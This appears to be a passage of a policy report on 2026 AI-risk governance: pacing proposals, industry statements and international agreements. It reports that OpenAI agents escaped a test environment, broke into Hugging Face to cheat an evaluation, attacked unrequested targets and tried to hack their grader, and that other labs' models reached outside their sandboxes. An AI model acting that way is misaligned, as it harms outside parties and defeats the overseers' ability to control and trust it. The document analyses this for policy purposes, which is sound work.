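In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had delayed a product rather than its research, and in June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

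Mythos also changed what Amodei was willing to ask for. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he conceded that before Mythos, Anthropic and many other safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effect on jobs. He wrote that these were not enough, but "they have felt like all that was possible." This is an unusually frank account of a company limiting its requests to fit the Overton window. He now wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He added that governments might later need even stricter rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

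At the time, Amodei was looking mainly to cooperation among democracies. The Toda Peace Institute replied that managing risks on the scale he described would take more than one coalition. It proposed that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next big advance. It also proposed that a body with wider legitimacy have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

### The July break-in

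On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face found no sign that the break-in had altered its public models or data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI tightened its test security and said this would slow its research.

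Amodei (2026) also described the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He wrote that many agents had worked as a group, and that some had sacrificed themselves for its success. They had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei added that milder incidents of the same kind had happened at other companies, including his own.

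Earlier evidence that AI might escape control came mostly from simulations, but the July agents broke into a real company. The incident is therefore evidence on whether AI tends to undermine human control, a question that had divided experts. It is weaker evidence on whether AI could do so on a scale that people could not reverse, because Hugging Face repaired its systems.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

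A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their only request was that the US government back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare the means of slowing down and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

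The signatories argued that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress would no longer be limited by how fast people work. Society might then need to slow that progress, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. In terms of the two-state example, they wanted tools that would raise p, each side's confidence that the other will hold back.

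There were 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. They were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but many were senior. Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann, signed. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Fortune (2026) adds Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The next day Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

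Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 pause letter, so this was a real change. The request was also much easier to accept, because signing it did not oblige any company to delay a model and governments would do most of the work of building the tools.

### A resignation

In early September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the AI companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Pachocki also urged the industry to slow down, according to the OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026).

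On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which reprints an interview from *Time*, says the post had more than 90 million views in its first 24 hours. By the next day it had passed 115 million. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so these figures don't measure how many people believed the warning.

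Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so he was hard to accuse of advertising, like Hinton in 2023. He told *Time* that no single breakthrough had made him leave, but that he had concluded progress was speeding up and was not under control. His post gave an insider's judgement and did not reveal a hidden danger, so its value depends on how many other insiders share that judgement. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a summary written by AI, reports that Anthropic's head of alignment echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution.

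### Amodei's September essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the July break-in had shown him what badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

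He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

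The evaluators are meant to make the later steps possible, since a rival has little reason to believe a promise that nobody checks. They somewhat resemble the American monitors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, except that they would work inside the AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can report a broken promise but cannot punish it.

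Amodei also explained that a pause had "made little sense" to him in 2023 because he did not see what researchers would have done with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people well, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 models misbehaved in ways that researchers could learn from. He argued that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two.

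This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but it addresses only part of the 2023 letter. The signatories also wanted six months to write shared safety rules and arrange independent audits, which could begin without a dangerous model. Three years later, Amodei's first step was to let in independent evaluators.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction.

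### Demands from outside the companies

On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, the non-profits AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and CeSIA published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). CeSIA, a French group, had earlier refused to sign a submission that named no risks. The three groups put the danger of losing control in the new statement's opening sentence. Within four days, 22 organisations had signed it.

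The signatories asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They observed that companies currently set their own limits, measure themselves against them and judge the results. They wanted governments to turn these private limits into a common threshold and have an independent party verify that companies stay within it. Under their proposal, an authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems were safe, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

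The demand about internal systems is important because self-improvement happens inside the company. A rule that applied only to released models would not cover a company that kept its best model to itself and used it to build a better one.

Others asked for more, including a worldwide halt to frontier AI, according to the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. On 12 November non-profits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders'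 warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If a court accepts such statements as evidence, executives will have a reason to warn the public less often.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what an American law should contain:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
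2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. (A voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September had recommended something similar.)
4. Under a "speed limit", a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
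5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Progress compounds when each model helps to build the next, and a wait lengthens each round. It also gives people time to examine a model before they use it to build the next one. Research can continue during the wait because staff can still use older models.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei still considered a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that powerful AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

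OpenAI made its own appeal the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

### Would the rules protect the big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, had answered the September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down themselves if they were worried. He thought product liability should discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, and he opposed making them seek approval for their models. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying "I think this is becoming a panic". In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies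 they are supposed to restrain. He wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that make small custom models could not.

Amodei's five principles apply to frontier models, so most of those businesses would be exempt unless lawmakers set the threshold badly. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. If lawmakers later extended the rules to these models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger. It is already plausible for a medium-sized company about to reach the frontier, as it was under OpenAI's 2023 scheme.

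A company's position on state laws is another test of its motives. A company that wanted to capture regulation would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he said that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. But a draft bill from Anthropic had leaked in October, and critics said it would weaken the states' efforts, so lawmakers should judge the company by the text of the bills it supports.

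Sacks's alternatives also have problems. A court can't make a company pay more than it is worth, so liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost far more. Amodei wanted liability in addition to regulation. Telling companies to slow down voluntarily doesn't address their stated reason for not doing so, which is that each expects its rivals to carry on.

Many on the left share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) makes the same case and asks for strict rules that also cover the harm AI has already done.

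### How much time would pacing buy?

People who want a halt think Amodei is offering far too little. In September Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared his plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the sequel, Häggström (2026) raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days.

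This may even be too generous, since Häggström assumed that all progress stops during each wait. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
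| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the group favours a pause. Lifland nevertheless welcomes the waiting period as a first step and wants a longer one. He estimates that postponing the training run while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the waiting period Amodei suggested in November would add less than half a year. To gain a year or two, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the fifth principle, the vaguest of the five, would have to provide most of the extra time.

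This reflects a disagreement about how long the safety work will take. Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

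Häggström wants Anthropic to stop alone, whatever its competitors do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Stopping alone achieves nothing in the two-state example, which assumes that the rival's race is just as dangerous. That assumption is too pessimistic if the company that stops is in the lead, because its rivals would need time to catch up. The time gained would be at most about the length of that lead. Any larger benefit would have to come from raising awareness, if the shock of a leading company stopping persuaded governments to act.

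### Warning about AI while building it

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement against the company. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces", because they warned the public about self-improving AI while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage.

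Anthropic's own filings support much of this. According to the institute, the company told investors that its model Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and that AI might "imminently" speed up its progress dramatically. The institute also says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned earlier promises to pause unsafe development. It had made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024.

Amodei's defence is that a successful company that takes precautions pushes others to do the same, because customers and job applicants notice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz replies that competitors then have to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better precautions. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's precautions inadequate.

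Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race he deplored. Amodei's concern did not lead him to postpone the sale of shares. We can roughly judge the sincerity of a warning by what the person giving it gave up. Coxon gave up his shares, while Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay set it back a few days, which is modest evidence that it would accept a large sacrifice. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and his conflict of interest is a good reason to agree.

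### Was the break-in a focusing event?

The July incident may not have caused the companies' change of position. Their employees published *Pacing the Frontier* a week later, but senior staff at rival companies would probably need longer than that to agree on a text, so they had probably begun before the disclosure. The request was also about automated research, which had worried people for months. On 8 June, the Future of Life Institute had responded to a warning from Anthropic about self-improvement. At the end of July, Axios attributed the new momentum to a summer of leaps in AI's capabilities.

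The best evidence that the incident mattered is the change between Amodei's June and September essays. In June he asked for mandatory tests, and in September he asked the industry to slow down, giving the break-in as one of his two reasons. His other reason, which he listed first, was the acceleration of AI, and that might have led him to the same conclusion a little later.

The break-in had a quicker effect in Congress. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. Like the employees, the two men had probably started work before the disclosure. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, which favour people who already have a proposal. The atomic scientists of 1945, by contrast,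 had no detailed plan ready.

Proposals were ready, but by 2 December VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws since Amodei's first essay. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians were losing patience with the executives' warnings by late October. The July incident had also given politicians little to show their voters. Castle Bravo had harmed ordinary fishermen, but the known victim in July was another AI company, whose chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation afterwards.

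## September to December 2026: what governments agreed and refused

Between September and November 2026, governments signed, announced or proposed at least seven measures on AI risk, none of which is binding yet. Most deal with sharing information about incidents or agreeing on common tests, the two mildest requests on the campaigners' scale. No government agreed to slow frontier AI development.

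| Date | Measure | Who took part | How far it goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 countries and the European Commission, later 32 countries | Mandatory testing, perhaps an oversight body | Appeal |
| 24–25 September | Incident channel and dialogue | United States, China | Sharing information | Political agreement |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump, six companies | Controls and audits inside each company | Voluntary |
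| 9 November | Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 AI company heads by 23 November | Sharing information, some outside testing | Voluntary |
| 19 November | Understanding on military AI | United States, China | A red line | Spoken, by the American account |
| 21 November | Decision on autonomous weapons | Governments at a UN arms conference | Talks about red lines | Legal force undecided |
| 23 November | AI Risk Management Framework | UN secretary-general, Barbados | Common testing and independent oversight | Proposal |

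### September at the UN

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These figures are a fair measure of how much governments' attention to AI has grown, but a poor measure of what governments want, because a leader worried about jobs counts the same as one worried about extinction.

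On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, so ambassadors could question both the developer and the victim. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but this meeting was only a briefing.

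The most ambitious text of the week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came from Finland and Norway. It opens by noting that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. This suggests that the summer's incidents influenced governments as well as companies, although officials may have started work on the text earlier. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed.

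Mandatory testing goes beyond anything governments endorsed at Bletchley or the later summits. But signing the call does not make testing compulsory in a leader's own country, and most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies. Countries without such companies could still bar untested models from their markets.

### The agreement between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

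Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi's phrase is so general that almost any policy would satisfy it, though it sounds more cooperative than Trump's.

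According to the American summary quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. OpenAI had asked governments for something similar the same week.

The Chinese statement matches the American one on these points, though Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) describes it as one page long and light on details. The accounts differ more in how they present the agreement:

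- The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Chinese officials went on saying "AI", and so did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
- China's commerce ministry said the first round took place under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House presented the dialogue as a new institution.
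- A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), promised to keep talking to Washington but said the UN should play the central role in governing AI.

The difference in vocabulary could cause misunderstandings later. In the American documents, an "SI incident" is any serious AI incident, so the phrase does not show that Washington has accepted campaigners' warnings about machines that far exceed humans. An American official using the White House's definition would read a proposal to ban superintelligence as a ban on all AI. The connection with trade has more immediate effects. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs the American side, so the AI talks have a senior official's attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt them.

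Neither government has explained when it would use the channel. It is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

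### What the hotline of 1963 did

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded, and he later broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles over the radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up the link in June 1963. They chose written messages so that translators would have time to work and nobody would mishear a word.

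The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought America was joining the war. If an American AI model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could use an AI incident channel to warn Beijing, which might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack.

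The hotline was much less useful when one government meant to do what the other feared. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied with an explanation that Carter considered plainly false. The hotline also did nothing to slow the arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the line opened to about 40,000 in 1986. The partial test ban followed the hotline agreement within weeks, but both grew out of the same change of mood after the Cuban crisis, so there is little reason to think one caused the other.

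A closer model for the AI channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of missile tests aimed in the other's direction. Washington and Beijing have no public list of AI events that they must report to each other.

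Another problem with an AI alert is that the government sending it may not know what has happened. The hotline mostly avoided this because presidents controlled their own bombers. Companies run the frontier models, so Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped model only after the company has noticed the escape and reported it. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules. It also depends on the other government answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

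Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the warning. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that a break-in by an American model is an accident. If Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, receiving one raises their estimate to 97%. If Washington would also send a warning after 90% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story, their estimate stays at 80% and the warning is worthless. A warning is more believable when it includes instructions for stopping the intrusion, which a deliberate attacker would want to keep secret.

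In the earlier two-state example, the channel does little to raise p, each side's confidence that the other will hold back, because a state can promise to report accidents and still race as fast as possible. The channel is useful because it makes the race somewhat less likely to start a war.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

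1. Companies monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
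4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. The first layer is a response to disclosures by Meta and OpenAI over the summer that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its own in which models got into other organisations' systems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. All of these commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though its drafters said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei, who had asked for a slowdown earlier that month, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

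In Seoul in 2024, five of these six companies (all but Nvidia) promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. The new accord gives more detail about who checks the company, but its four layers never require the company to stop. The reports also go to the company's own board, so foreign governments would not necessarily see them, even though they would need such information before they could trust an American promise to slow down.

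The accord might still have helped inside OpenAI. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly could have overruled the executives. But the committee would have to be willing to delay a product, and the accord leaves that choice to the company.

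### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were the first to sign. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors at the White House six weeks earlier, so they probably did not object to outside checks as such.

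Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they could sell in a country's market. This is only a suggestion for now, but if a large market such as the European Union adopted the rule, the voluntary Call would in effect become compulsory for any company that wanted to sell there, whatever the US government's position. The rule would have less effect on a company that kept its best model for internal research.

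Smaller groups of countries made their own arrangements. On 12 November Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance as well as cooperation on compute and defence. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about that agreement on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

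### Shenzhen and the missing dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. As in September, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety.

Bessent had raised expectations in a speech nine days earlier, saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. Such an exchange would have moved the two countries from sharing information about accidents towards common testing. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

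It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent gave CNBC an interview on 20 November, after returning from China. In AsiaOne's account, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the presidents' discussions but mentions no separate session on AI and no exchange of testing methods. The presidents may have counted their own conversation as the promised exchange, since The Korea Times had taken the November date to mean their meeting. Either way, there is no published result on testing.

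Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements, but he described it in two different ways. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an offensive and then let drones pick their own targets would comply with the second version but break the first.

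The announcement also rests on his word. Until Beijing publishes its own version, nobody can say which of the two it accepts, or whether it regards the conversation as a commitment. Biden and Xi had at least both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover far more weapons and be even harder to check, because an inspector examining a drone could not easily tell whether a person had approved its last target.

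If the understanding holds, it is the only red line that the two leading AI powers accepted in these months. It concerns how armies use AI and would not restrict the training of frontier models. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The United States had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting.

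### Geneva takes up autonomous weapons

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

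The Geneva negotiators will have to define human involvement, which could turn a vague phrase like Bessent's into something armies can apply. But their timetable is slow, given that armies are already developing these weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supports an outright ban and calls it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill.

### Bridgetown and the UN's framework

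Two days later, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to begin talks on an AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it ready within a year. He also wanted countries to be open about serious incidents and near misses.

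Gill had told reporters beforehand that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That makes it easier to join, but a country could also endorse it and ignore the parts it disliked. Guterres said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that would mean pacing development, but nothing on his list would slow a developer down unless the independent overseers had the power to stop a model.

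The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Washington was to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected experts from China. Participants issued a call to action that asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Many governments have little ability to respond if a model attacks their systems, so the call is relevant to catastrophic risk even if it may look like a change of subject to campaigners against superintelligence. An alert from Washington would be of little use to a country with nobody to act on it, and Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six.

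Mottley wanted more than advice, and agreed with an interviewer that a laboratory should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank and that her government needed a "kill switch" for emergencies. She would make the switch a condition of sale, which Barbados could write into its own law or contracts without waiting for a treaty. The switch would let the government stop using a model it had bought, but would not stop an agent attacking a Barbadian bank from a server abroad. Barbados would need help from the country hosting the server to stop such an attack.

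### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

Two standing UN bodies, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025, could take up Guterres's framework. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and summarises evidence without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss that evidence. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at its first session, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

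The panel could do for AI what experts did for the nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958, when they worked out what a detection system could catch. Those experts had a specific question to answer because their governments were considering a ban, but the AI panel has no such assignment. On 22 November it published a brief on helping countries build their capacity that recommended testing AI systems in local languages. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Safeguards that work only in English are a real weakness, but fixing them will not help governments detect a secret training run.

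American support is also doubtful. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The General Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies, and the Bridgetown summit left it out too. A framework built on their work might therefore not apply to a frontier model that a government trained for its armed forces, even if the model were as dangerous as a civilian one.

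Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Guterres leaves office at the end of that month, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline he set.

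## What the campaigns have changed in opinion and policy

Campaigns on AI risk can change what people believe, how much they care and what politicians are willing to say. In the United States, where most polling has taken place, more people had come to think AI is dangerous by mid-2026, but few had made it a priority. Politicians' positions have changed a lot on some proposals and hardly at all on others.

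### Belief in the danger

The clearest evidence of change comes from the pollster YouGov, which asked Americans in 2023 and again in September 2026 whether they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Another poll that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

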